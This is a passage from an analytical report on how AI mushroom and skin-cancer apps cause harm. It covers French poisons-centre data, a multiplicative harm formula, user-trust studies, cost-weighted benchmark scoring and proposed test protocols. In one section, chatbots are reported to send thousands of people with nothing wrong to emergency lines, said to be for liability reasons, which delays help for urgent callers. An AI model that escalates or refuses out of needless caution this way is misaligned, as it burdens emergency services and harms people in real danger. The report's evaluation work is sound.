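A rough estimate also suggests that Nouvelle-Aquitaine had a jump in October 2022 nearly as large as the one in 2026. The region had about 12% of the national cases in 2021 and 16.9% of the meals that caused poisonings in 2022. Applying those shares to the October totals gives about 72 cases in October 2021 and 172 in October 2022, an increase of 2.4 times. This assumes that the region's share was the same in October as over the whole season, which may be wrong.

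Weather is the obvious alternative explanation. Experts who reviewed the 2022 season for ANSES concluded that the number of poisonings depends more on whether the weather suits mushrooms than on public warnings. In August 2023, rain brought the mushrooms up early, and ANSES's *Mushroom picking season has already begun* (2023) reported over 250 cases since the start of the month, twice as many as in 2022. The agency listed app errors among several causes. Yet that season ended with 23% fewer cases than the one before, and cases peaked in November instead of the usual October. Differences between one October and the next therefore partly reflect when the mushrooms appeared.

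Proving that weather caused the increase in 2026 would take at least a comparison of rainfall and temperature in the two autumns, which Leduc doesn't make. But the count has moved this much before, so we can't conclude from the increase alone that something new is responsible.

### App use in the case files

The case files are a more direct test, because some record how people identified what they ate. In its review of the 2021 season, ANSES found six people who had used an app, among 1,340 cases. For three of them, the app had identified a poisonous mushroom as an edible one. The other three fell ill even though the app had identified their mushrooms correctly. Two of them had eaten meadow waxcaps, which are edible, and the third had eaten a bolete too bitter to eat.

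People commonly get ill from edible mushrooms that are old, badly stored or undercooked, or from eating too many. In 2022, mycologists used foragers' photographs to identify the mushrooms in 377 of the meals that made people ill, and found only edible species in 202 of them (54%). An app that identified every mushroom correctly would not have prevented those illnesses, so a case file that mentions an app does not by itself show that the app made a mistake.

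In 2022 the number of people who had used an app rose from six to 30, but some of that rise probably came from a change in how the centres collected the information. In mid-October they introduced a questionnaire that asked callers how they had identified the mushrooms, and staff updated earlier files where they could. The new form nearly halved the number of missing answers. In 2023, with the form available from the start of the season, the number of app users fell to 13, while another 32 people had searched the internet, according to Food Safety News.

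The 30 people who had used an app in 2022 shared 19 meals. ANSES had information on identification for 660 of the 1,064 meals of foraged mushrooms, so those 19 meals made up 2.9% of the meals with this information. In 75% of the 660, nobody had checked the harvest at all.

What the files reveal about the 19 meals is patchy:

| What the centres knew | Meals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The app's answer and an expert's identification | 3 | Two poisonous species named as edible, one correct answer |
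| The expert's identification only | 5 | Poisonous species in three |
| The app's answer only | 2 | Both species edible, at least if well cooked |
| Neither | 9 | – |

In the two confirmed errors, the app misidentified a poisonous dapperling as a parasol mushroom and a livid pinkgill as a fairy ring champignon. The three poisonous meals in the second row included one of death caps. An app may have labelled them edible, or the forager may have ignored its warning. Between two and 16 meals therefore involved a dangerous error by an app. The upper figure excludes the meal for which the app was correct and the two meals in which experts found nothing poisonous.

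These numbers make it hard to blame apps for most of the one-month increase of 137 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine. In the second half of 2022, the centres knew of only 30 people in all of France who had used an app. If the share of cases involving an app had since grown tenfold, from 2.9% to 29%, apps would feature in about 61 of the region's 211 cases. That is less than half of the increase, even if all of those people would have stayed well without the app.

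However, the files have weaknesses that favour the apps. People may be embarrassed to admit that they trusted their phone, and information on identification was missing for more than a third of the foraged meals in 2022. The published counts also stop in 2023, and far more people now ask chatbots everyday questions. If the Bordeaux centre's files showed that 100 or more of the 211 had relied on an app or chatbot, Labadie would have a strong case.

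### Thousands of needless calls

In November 2026, staff at French poisons centres told Agence France-Presse that AI answers were prompting thousands of anxious people to call, many of whom had nothing wrong with them. Some reports blamed AI for the opposite error, telling people that dangerous mushrooms were safe. Calls in July and August rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140%, according to Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026). People asked about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had contained a slug. The Toulouse centre now takes 250 to 300 calls a day instead of about 100, as Korvaul (2026) reports in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois*.

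The evidence that AI is to blame is stronger for the surge in calls than for the poisonings. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, dates the surge to 23 July, when Google introduced AI-written summaries of search results in France. At least half of the callers say they have consulted Google or ChatGPT, and some apologise for ringing about something that seems trivial, explaining that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. These direct accounts of why people called are more informative than the share who consulted Google or ChatGPT, because worried people also searched the web before July and nobody has published the earlier share.

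According to Korvaul, the answers are alarming because developers want to avoid legal liability and so have their models refer people to an emergency line. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't come from the developers. A doctor and AI researcher at the Paris public hospitals wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude asking for better answers but had received no reply by late November.

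When a chatbot tells everyone to ring a poisons centre, other patients wait longer for help. Picek and colleagues had assumed that a false alarm about a mushroom at worst leaves the basket empty, which is true only for the forager. The Marseille centre has one line, which hospital doctors also use when they urgently need an antidote for an unconscious patient. It receives about 40 calls an hour between 6.30 and 10 in the evening, and at night a single member of staff answers. Katharina von Fabeck, the centre's head, warns that the wait could have serious consequences for someone whose life is in danger.

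The strain on staff has led two doctors to stop taking shifts at the Paris centre, despite help from students of pharmacy and medicine. On 14 October the centres' association asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year, and the ministry said it was studying solutions. The centres are considering a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during office hours. Their Belgian counterparts have changed their website to inform the public better, but it is too early to tell whether this has reduced calls.

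### How more calls can raise the count

The surge in calls also makes the poisoning count harder to interpret. ANSES counts people who have symptoms after eating mushrooms, but only if they or a doctor call a poisons centre. Someone with a mild stomach ache might once have called nobody, but if they now ask Google, get the centre's number and call it, they are counted. AI could therefore increase the number of recorded poisonings without causing more people to be poisoned.

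The size of this effect is uncertain. If people with symptoms became 51% more likely to call, matching the rise in Bordeaux's calls over the summer, the 74 cases of October 2025 would have become 112 with no change in the number of people who fell ill. With Marseille's 140% increase, they would have become 178. Both figures are probably too high, because many of the additional callers had no symptoms and should not count as cases. But even a much smaller effect would reduce the share of the increase that could be attributed to apps. Congested lines could also have lowered the count, if people with mild symptoms gave up waiting.

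Severe cases are a better guide, since someone with liver failure will end up in hospital whatever they find online, and the doctors there are likely to call a centre. The number of severe cases doesn't closely follow the total. From 2021 to 2022, all recorded cases rose by 44% while severe ones fell from 41 to 37, and 2019 had the highest total but only 27 severe cases. Large increases in the total therefore consist mostly of mild poisonings. If severe cases had also tripled in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, a greater willingness to call could hardly explain the increase.

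Severe cases are too few, though, for the national total to reveal a modest effect, such as apps causing five additional severe poisonings a year. They averaged about 34 a season from 2017 to 2024, and chance alone would move such a number by about 11 in either direction. The variation is larger still because people share meals, so cases cluster.

### Individual incidents and other countries' counts

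Individual incidents show that people get hurt after trusting an app. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Gare aux applis tueuses* reports that a family of three suffered severe poisoning after using computer-assisted recognition. That case led the Paris poisons centre to test two apps on photographs from worried callers. The poisoning of the family in Guizhou in July 2026 is a more recent example. Such reports can reveal a dangerous confusion that developers should correct, such as the one between a deadly *Amanita* and the edible termite-nest mushroom. They don't show how often apps cause harm, because the news doesn't cover families who eat correctly identified mushrooms.

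Call statistics from other countries also need careful interpretation. The Australian centre in Victoria received more than 400 mushroom calls in 2025. Close to 200 concerned children under five, who had not consulted an app, so those calls can't be evidence against the apps. In the French count for 2022, young children who had eaten a mushroom they found made up only 2% of cases. Much of this difference is probably because the Australian figure includes calls about children who never became ill, while the French count includes only people with symptoms. Germany had no national count until this year, when its new poisoning registry was due to start, according to Food Safety News.

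### The missing denominators

Even complete case files would record only the people who became ill. Judging whether an app makes foraging more dangerous also requires knowing how many people foraged and how they checked what they picked. In 2022, a pharmacist had checked the harvest before 31 of the French meals that ended in poisoning, and an app had been used before 19. These counts don't show that pharmacists are the greater danger, because French foragers traditionally take their baskets to a pharmacy, and more checks can produce more failures even if each check is safer.

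An app was involved in 2.9% of poisoning meals, but whether meals checked with an app were more or less likely to end in poisoning depends on how often foragers used apps. If they used an app for 1% of the wild mushroom meals they ate that season, a meal checked with an app was about three times as likely to end in poisoning as one without. If they used an app for 10%, it was about a quarter as likely. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of the app, because beginners probably use apps more than experienced foragers do and would make more mistakes anyway.

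The harm rate per meal is even less certain. Apps made between two and 16 dangerous errors among the 19 recorded meals of 2022. If the French ate 10,000 meals of app-checked mushrooms that season, the rate was between one in 5,000 and one in 625. If they ate a million, it was between one in 500,000 and one in 62,500. Both totals are guesses, because downloads don't show how many people ate what they photographed. Better case files could narrow the eightfold uncertainty about errors, but not the hundredfold uncertainty about the number of meals.

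## From test results to a harm rate

The French case files record the people who fell ill but not the meals that made nobody ill. We can also estimate harm by starting with everyone who photographs something and multiplying the probabilities of each step between the photograph and an injury. Most of these probabilities are unknown, but listing them shows which ones a recognition test can measure.

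### The calculation

For a mushroom or plant app,

harm per query = *c* × *h* × *d* × *a* × *i*.

The table defines the five factors and applies them to a million queries. All the values are invented, and each is a share of the cases remaining after the row above.

| Factor | Invented value | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| *c*: the user is thinking of eating the object | 2% | 20,000 |
| *h*: the object is harmful | 5% | 1,000 |
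| *d*: the app makes a dangerous error | 10% | 100 |
| *a*: the user acts on the answer | 20% | 20 |
| *i*: eating the object injures the user | 50% | 10 |

That makes ten injuries per million queries. Because the factors multiply, a change in any one of them changes the total in proportion.

| Change to one factor | Injuries per million queries |
|---|---|
| *c* rises to 10%, as it might in an app that only foragers use | 50 |
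| *h* falls to 1% | 2 |
| *d* falls to 1% | 1 |
| *a* rises to 60% | 30 |
| *i* falls to 5%, because only serious injuries count | 1 |

The uncertainties multiply too. If each factor could be half or twice its assumed value, the total could be anywhere from 0.3 to 320 injuries.

The formula does not include overall accuracy. If an update raised the app's accuracy from 80% to 90%, but all 100,000 corrected answers were about garden flowers that nobody meant to eat, there would still be ten injuries. If the developers instead eliminated all 100 dangerous errors, wrong answers would injure nobody, but accuracy would rise by at most 0.01 percentage points.

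Multiplying averages can also understate harm, because people may be more likely to act on the most convincing errors. Suppose half of the 1,000 harmful mushrooms closely resemble a prized edible species. The app labels 19% of these lookalikes as edible and users eat 35% of those, while for the other half the figures are 1% and 5%. The simple averages are still 10% and 20%, but users now eat about 33 harmful mushrooms instead of 20, which causes about 17 injuries. The value of *a* therefore has to come from people who received a dangerous error, not from app users in general.

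The same formula works for a mole if "acting" means not seeing a doctor and "injury" means a cancer gets worse in the meantime. The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms, such as needless operations, wasted pesticide and blocked emergency lines. That harm needs a separate calculation.

### Whether people follow the answer

*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) examines what people would do after an app rates a mole. The researchers asked 879 members of a Rotterdam hospital's patient panel to imagine using such an app, out of either worry or curiosity. Each participant saw high-risk and low-risk results, some from AI alone and some from AI with a dermatologist's check. The table shows what they said they would do after a low-risk result.

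| Reason for use and source of the result | No appointment unless the mole changed | Appointment when they had time | Appointment within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, AI alone | 43.8% | 20.3% | 35.8% |
| Worry, AI and dermatologist | 56.2% | 14.8% | 29.0% |
| Curiosity, AI alone | 46.7% | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| Curiosity, AI and dermatologist | 57.8% | 14.5% | 27.7% |

If people reacted the same way to a wrong low-risk result, *a* would be about 45% for AI alone, more than twice the invented value. But the participants were stating intentions about an imaginary mole. They were 62 years old on average, and a fifth had already had skin cancer. Some of those who would have stayed at home might also have done so without an app.

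The dermatologist's check made people more willing to follow the advice, which helps when the advice is right but does harm when it is wrong. Among worried users, the check would have to catch at least 22% of the wrong low-risk results (1 − 43.8/56.2) to offset their greater willingness to stay at home. A careful dermatologist may well catch that many, but a reassuring logo would catch none.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a large field experiment at a Chinese hospital that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The chatbot routinely cautioned against medicines, especially antibiotics and traditional Chinese remedies, and readily recommended diagnostic tests. Access changed the care patients used and, according to a survey, made them less likely to comply with their doctors. So chatbot advice can influence people even when they are about to see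 an expert. Most of this advice was cautious, though, and people may respond differently to an answer they hoped to hear.

Users ignore many of the suggestions chatbots give them, but they aren't good at picking out the wrong ones. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of the participants' final answers included one. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right, and participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were right.

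This is a problem because a dangerous error usually looks reasonable. In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, an interview study, several health-app users said they didn't need to understand a recommendation to follow it, as long as it seemed sensible. The name of an edible lookalike will seem sensible to almost any beginner. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an earlier experiment with 300 participants, found that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

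People may be more careful when they know the stakes are high. Some blind participants in *Say It My Way*, a study of AI tools that describe images, trusted the tools with food and clothing but asked a sighted person about medicines. One participant felt more confident when repeating a question produced the same answer. This is a weak check, because a model that confuses two mushrooms will often confuse them again.

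Two experiments tested reliance on a mushroom app without requiring participants to eat any mushrooms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which 328 visitors to an Austrian art festival hunted mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest with an app on a tablet. Some saw only the app's answer. Others also saw example pictures and which parts of the picture had influenced the answer. This second group made better decisions about which mushrooms were edible and which to pick, but their trust in the app was not significantly different.

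*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation in a study with 501 participants. Showing the most similar known pictures helped most overall. Explanations seemed particularly useful when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or to trust a right one. An app's display can therefore change *a* while its classifier, and so its benchmark score, stays the same.

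A warning can also reduce harm by lowering *a*. If it persuaded half of the people who would have eaten the mushroom not to, it would prevent as many injuries as halving the number of dangerous errors. There is little good evidence on whether warnings do this. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers on AI answers were ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents, mostly young and highly educated, who rated their own trust. The study also didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimers, so it's unclear whether they dismissed them or never noticed them.

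### How many harmful specimens a test needs

A recognition test can supply *d*, but only if it includes enough harmful specimens. Suppose an app has a chance *p* of passing any harmful specimen as harmless. It will get through *n* specimens without a dangerous error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

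because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

To show that an app passes fewer than one in 1,000 poisonous mushrooms as edible, a test therefore needs 3,000 poisonous specimens and no dangerous errors. With one error it would need about 4,700, and with two about 6,300. If 5% of the mushrooms that people photograph are poisonous, researchers would have to collect about 60,000 ordinary finds to get 3,000 poisonous ones.

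Published tests are far smaller. The last column below gives the best upper limit that each could have achieved with a perfect result.

| Test | Harmful cases | Upper limit with no dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and Agarwal, skin apps | 51 cancers | 6% |
| Belgian Poison Centre, mushroom tool | 63 toxic mushrooms | 5% |
| Study behind SkinVision's 95% claim | 285 cancers and precancers | 1% |
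| Quesma's chat experiment, per model | 360 photographs of poisonous mushrooms | 0.8% |

The actual limits for the first three are higher because the apps did make dangerous errors. Even a large clinical audit is too small. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers 1,230 suspicious lesions that an AI system assessed at a British hospital trust over three months. If all of them had been cancers and the system had caught every one, the upper limit would still have been about one in 400.

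The rule also works only if the specimens are independent and representative of the ones people will photograph. Ten pictures of one death cap don't count as ten trials. An app with a good average can still get one species wrong nearly every time. Quesma's experiment had only about 19 photographs per species, so even a perfect result for one species is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%.

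One in 1,000 may be stricter than necessary, depending on the other factors. With the invented values for *c*, *h*, *a* and *i*, an app causes 100 × *d* injuries per million queries. To keep that to one injury, *d* must be no more than 1%, which a test could show with 300 poisonous specimens and no errors. If users acted on 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, the test would need 900 poisonous specimens and no errors to show that the app met the same target.

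### Scores that penalise dangerous errors more

A benchmark can at least weight some errors more heavily than others, as FungiCLEF, an annual mushroom-recognition competition, did. In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024) set a penalty of 100 for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for the reverse. They ranked the entries by the share of wrong names, by the average penalty for confusing edible and poisonous species, and by the sum of the two, which decided the official winner. A different team came first in each ranking.

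Suppose calling a poisonous mushroom edible is 100 times as bad as calling an edible one poisonous. If a mushroom has a probability *p* of being poisonous, the expected loss is 100*p* for calling it edible and 1 − *p* for calling it poisonous. Calling it edible has the lower expected loss only if *p* is below 1/101, or about 1%. A program that picks the most likely species could call a mushroom edible even if it had a 40% chance of being poisonous.

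The winning team, IES, used a rule of this kind to avoid naming an edible species when there was a significant chance that the specimen was poisonous. In *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024) compare that entry with two of their own, one submitted after the competition, and with a simple model from the organisers.

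| Entry | Right name | Average cost of edible–poisonous confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues, late entry | 79.0% | 0.165 |
| IES | 70.8% | 0.070 |
| Chiu and colleagues, first entry | 60.5% | 1.649 |
| Organisers' simple model | 50.7% | 0.660 |

A developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the more dangerous model in both of these comparisons. The late entry was eight percentage points more accurate at naming mushrooms than IES, but its confusion cost was more than twice as high. The first entry was ten percentage points more accurate than the simple model, but its confusion cost was two and a half times as high.

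The ranking also depends on the cost of 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible. At a cost of 50, the late entry would almost certainly have had a lower total cost than IES. An average cost can't go straight into the harm formula, because *d* is a share of the poisonous finds alone. A cost of 0.070 means at most seven dangerous errors per 10,000 finds, but if 5% of the finds were poisonous, *d* could be as high as 1.4%. A plain error rate is more useful. Chiu and colleagues report that the 2023 winner had a confusion rate of 5.31% for poisonous species and 2.05% for edible ones. With *d* at 5.31%, the invented example would produce about five injuries instead of ten.

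The penalties in SnakeCLEF, a sister competition, differ less. *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2024* (Picek, Hrúz and Durso, 2024) lists penalties of 5 for calling a venomous snake harmless, 2 for calling a harmless snake venomous, 2 for confusing two venomous species and 1 for confusing two harmless ones. If the choice is between one venomous and one harmless species, naming the harmless one has the lower expected penalty when the chance that the snake is venomous is below 2/7, or about 29%.

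That would be terrible advice for someone about to pick up the snake. But the organisers designed the score for a doctor treating a bite according to the model's first answer, and they wanted to reduce both the danger to life and the waste of antivenom. Weights that suit a hospital with little antivenom can be wrong for a hiker, so a cost-weighted score is a guide to safety only for the decision it was designed for.

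SnakeCLEF also has a combined score from 0 to 100, which gives the most weight to not classifying venomous snakes as harmless. In *Watch out Venomous Snake Species*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised their score from 91.98 to 93.65 by classifying a snake as venomous whenever their model had low confidence and any of its top five predictions was a venomous species. They won that year's competition.

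The combined score is easy to mistake for accuracy. *Transfer Learning with Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Snake Identification* (2024) reproduces a ranking from that year in which the leading entry scored 85.6 but identified only 72.0% of the snakes correctly. A program that labeled every snake as the same venomous species would score about 55, because it would never call a venomous snake harmless.

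Weighting the errors doesn't make the photographs more realistic, either. SnakeCLEF's southern African test set included pictures from people who wanted a snake identified, and the organisers consider it their most realistic. The best combined score there was 75, compared with 91 in Central America and 81 in India. The best team's penalty per snake was about 0.8 in both southern Africa and India. The total penalty was much lower in southern Africa, which the organisers suggest may be because it has fewer harmless species that mimic venomous ones. But the Indian set contained about five times as many snakes, so the totals don't show that the African snakes were easier to identify.

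Competitions don't always keep such penalties. FungiCLEF 2025 ranked entries by top-5 accuracy and did not penalize confusing poisonous species with edible ones, although its records include toxicity. Janouskova and colleagues explain that five names can serve as a shortlist for experts. That is a reasonable aim for a competition about rare fungi, but a forager can't estimate *d* from top-5 accuracy.

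### Harm compared with having no app

Ten injuries per million queries is a gross figure. Some of the injured people might have eaten the mushroom anyway, and the app's correct warnings may have stopped other people from eating a poisonous one. Net harm is the number of injuries with the app minus the number the same users would have had without it.

Let *b* be the share of the harmful mushrooms that people would have eaten without the app. If everyone who gets a correct warning, or no name, leaves the mushroom alone, then

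net harm per harmful mushroom = *i* × (*d* × *a* − *b*).

In the invented example, *d* × *a* is 2%, so the app does more good than harm only if people would otherwise have eaten more than 2% of the harmful mushrooms they photographed.

| Harmful mushrooms eaten without the app | Injuries without it | Injuries with it | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | none |
| 3% | 15 | 10 | 5 fewer |

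The same app, with the same test results, can therefore harm cautious beginners and help reckless ones. It can also change how many people forage. For someone who would have bought mushrooms in a shop if the app didn't exist, *b* is zero and any injury adds to net harm.

People poison themselves without apps. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, cites 133,700 mushroom poisonings recorded in the United States between 1999 and 2019. Its average of 7,428 a year fits 18 years of data better than the stated period. About 700 of the poisonings (roughly one in 190) caused significant harm, and 52 (roughly one in 2,600) were fatal, so *i* depends heavily on what counts as an injury. The counts don't supply *b*, because they leave out the poisonous mushrooms that people looked at and left alone.

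A comparison group can show what happens without the app. The Rotterdam trial of SkinVision had one for diagnoses and costs, and Bean and colleagues had one for medical decisions. Their control group could use any method they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. On their own, the three chatbots in the study identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, in 56.3%. People using the chatbots chose the right course of action in at most 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The control group was better at identifying a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users'.

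The scenarios were fictional, and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old. Newer ones might draw more information from users, which was part of the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out details the chatbot needed. The chatbots' exam scores did not reveal this problem. They sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20% in the scenarios. Simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

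## Evaluation protocols that would predict harm

Benchmark photographs, like exam scores and simulated patients, are a poor guide to what happens when real people use an app. Predicting harm better takes several tests, because each measures a different step between photograph and injury. Testing an app's answers is fairly cheap, but testing what people do with those answers costs far more, so it makes sense to do that last, and only for apps that did well on the earlier tests.

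### Photographs that users really sent

Testing should start with a random sample of the photographs people have sent to the app, or with every photograph from a particular week. Unreadable pictures should count as failures. This test measures how well the app works in use and the mix of objects people photograph. A developer already has the pictures, but outside researchers have to find contributors, as Google did for the SCIN skin photographs.

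For *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (2024), Ward, Li and colleagues showed an advertisement to about 657,000 people who had searched on a phone for a phrase such as "rash pictures". Of these, 13.7% clicked on it, and 6.4% of those who clicked sent photographs. The team received 5,749 submissions in 251 days, and 5,033 remained after they removed spam, duplicates and unsafe images, such as any that might show a child. Unlike most benchmark builders, they kept cases that dermatologists could not diagnose in the dataset and labelled them as such.

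Most of the photographs were sharp, and sharpness had almost no relation to the dermatologists' confidence (a correlation of 0.054, where 1 would be perfect). Background information seems to have mattered more. Dermatologists could suggest a diagnosis for 93% of submissions when three of them saw the pictures along with ten facts from the contributor, but for only 59% when one saw just the pictures. Some of that gap must come from having three dermatologists instead of one, but a test should still give the app both the picture and whatever other information real users would provide.

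SCIN is still a sample of volunteers. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement contributed, two thirds of the contributors who reported their sex were women, and 54% of the conditions were less than a week old. Someone who has had the same mole for ten years is unlikely to search for "rash pictures". A developer can avoid this problem by sampling at random from an app's own uploads.

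### A correct answer for every case

The researchers then have to find out what each photograph really showed, including the objects the app called harmless. Otherwise they can't count the app's most dangerous errors. SCIN doesn't meet this requirement, because dermatologists labelled the cases from the pictures and the contributors' answers, and Ward and colleagues warn that these labels are not equivalent to a clinical diagnosis.

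The reference standard for a mushroom requires the specimen, and for a diseased crop it may require a laboratory test. For moles, Freeman and colleagues recommend tissue examination, plus follow-up of lesions that are not removed. An advisory panel to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also generally favoured tissue examination, though some members would accept expert agreement for certain benign lesions, according to the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026). Follow-up is the slowest part of a skin study because it can take a year or more.

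A cheaper method is to check every lesion the app flags but only a random share of those it passes, then scale up the number of cancers found in that share. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, an app with 80% sensitivity caught eight of ten cancers and passed 774 lesions. If researchers followed up a random fifth of the 774, they would find neither of the missed cancers about 64% of the time (0.8²) and would conclude that the app had caught every cancer. If they found one, they would count it as five and estimate a sensitivity of 62% (eight of 13). The estimated number of missed cancers is right on average, but it varies far too much from sample to sample to be reliable in a study of this size.

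### Look-alikes and objects outside the list

Few ordinary photographs show harmful cases. Only 1.35% of the SCIN cases, or about 68, were malignant or premalignant, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. At the rate SCIN grew, it would take about three years to collect 300 such cases, which is enough to put an upper bound of 1% on an app's miss rate if the app missed none.

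Researchers need to add harmful cases to their test sets, along with harmless look-alikes and objects the app has no label for. Specialists have to find these, which takes time and money. Ordinary people should still take the photographs, or the added cases will be easier to identify than the ones users send.

The enlarged set has far too many harmful cases to represent ordinary use, so its raw error rate would mislead. The remedy is to divide the harmful cases into groups, measure the error rate in each, and weight it by the group's share of the harmful cases in the random sample:

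*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d* is the overall rate of dangerous errors, *d*₁ is the rate in the first group and *w*₁ is that group's share.

### The whole answer

Next, graders read everything the user would see. They need a rule researchers set in advance, such as counting an answer as dangerous if it would give a beginner reason to eat a poisonous mushroom. They shouldn't know the species. They should also grade answers about harmless specimens, so that a tool can't do well by warning about everything. If the app asks for another photograph, the tester should supply one and the graders should judge the final answer. Quesma's chatbot experiment left out this step.

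Testers need to ask a chatbot each question more than once and in different wordings, because the same question can produce different answers and people phrase it differently. With 1,000 photographs, three wordings and two attempts at each, there are 6,000 answers. Two graders who each spend a minute on every answer would need 200 hours in total. A company with a million users can afford that, but a volunteer project would find it harder.

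### Ordinary users and their decisions

In a user trial, people with no special training photograph real specimens with their own phones and say what they would do next. Researchers randomly assign some to use the app and the rest to use whatever they normally would. The trial accounts for poor photographs and misplaced trust in the app, and measures how people would have managed without it. It requires hundreds of participants, a supply of specimens and experts on site.

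The FDA already requires a version of this comparison for some skin devices. Manufacturers must show that doctors who use the device are more accurate than doctors who don't, and that results are consistent across operators and in difficult conditions. These doctors are trained in skin cancer, so the need for such a trial is surely greater when the user is a beginner.

### Records after release

Finally, poisons centres and clinics should record which app or chatbot a patient used, its version and its exact answer, preferably as a screenshot. They also need an expert's identification of the object. In *Mushrooming Risk*, Claypool (2024) describes calling an ambulance after eating honey mushrooms and becoming dizzy with fear that they were a deadly look-alike. Claypool had apparently identified them correctly, using books, websites and an app, and later blamed panic and perhaps undercooking.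 If the record showed only that Claypool had used an app, the case would look like a poisoning caused by the app.

French health authorities already advise foragers to photograph their harvest before cooking it, so that a poisons centre can choose the right treatment. The same photograph could help establish whether the app was wrong. Recording all this takes staff time, which French centres don't have in the evenings, but they could text the questions once the emergency is over. Developers would have to supply the number of queries, since the centres can't calculate a rate without it.

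### A protocol for a mushroom app

Suppose a developer wants to know how often an app will injure foragers. The numbers here are invented. For one autumn, the app asks everyone who photographs a mushroom whether they are thinking of eating it, and 2% say yes. The developer invites a random selection of those who say yes to mail their mushrooms to a laboratory, and 2,000 do. A mycologist looks at the photographs the same day and phones anyone who may have found something poisonous. The call can't affect the test because the app has already given its answer.

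The laboratory identifies all 2,000 specimens, using DNA where necessary, and finds that 100 are poisonous. Graders judge that the app gave a dangerous answer for six of them. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, and six errors are too few to show much about which species the app gets dangerously wrong. The researchers therefore collect another 900 poisonous specimens with the help of mushroom clubs, 300 from each of three groups, and have beginners photograph them where they grow.

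| Group | Share of poisonous finds in the random sample | Dangerous answers among 300 added specimens | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic species on the app's list | 80% | 12 (4%) | 3.2% |
| Deadly species on the list | 15% | 30 (10%) | 1.5% |
| Poisonous species missing from the list | 5% | 120 (40%) | 2.0% |
| All | 100% | 162 of 900 (18%) | 6.7% |

The raw error rate in the enlarged set is 18%, but the weighted rate is 6.7%. The weights are uncertain because they come from only 100 finds. If missing species made up 10% of the poisonous finds and less toxic listed species made up 75%, the weighted rate would be 8.5%. The developer should also report the 10% error rate for deadly species separately, since those errors do the most damage.

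The user trial then shows that people would act on 30% of the dangerous answers, so with the app they would eat about 2% of the poisonous mushrooms. If people without it would eat 3%, the trial needs about 3,800 judgements of poisonous specimens in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 380 people per group if each judges ten, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

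If half of the people who eat a poisonous mushroom fall ill, these figures imply ten injuries per million queries. The developer should then expect about 20 injuries from two million queries the next autumn. If half of the injured call a poisons centre and mention the app, the centres should record about ten cases, though chance could move the count to anywhere between roughly 4 and 17. A count of 40 would mean at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. No developer has published this comparison, which is the only real check on the forecast.

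### Reporting guidelines and bias tools

Medical researchers already have guidelines for reporting many of these details. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a checklist that more than 240 people helped to develop. It adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests. Researchers who follow it state whether they used a consecutive, random or convenience sample, how they handled unclear results and who the intended users are. They also state whether the condition is distributed in the data as it would be among those users.

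If the skin-app studies had followed this checklist, readers could have quickly spotted most of their biases. But the biases would still have been there, because researchers can test a convenience sample and still comply by reporting it.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the first small studies of an AI system in live care, is closer to the user trial. Researchers who follow it report how often users followed the system's advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study. It is for systems that support decisions about patients, so researchers studying foragers would have to adapt it.

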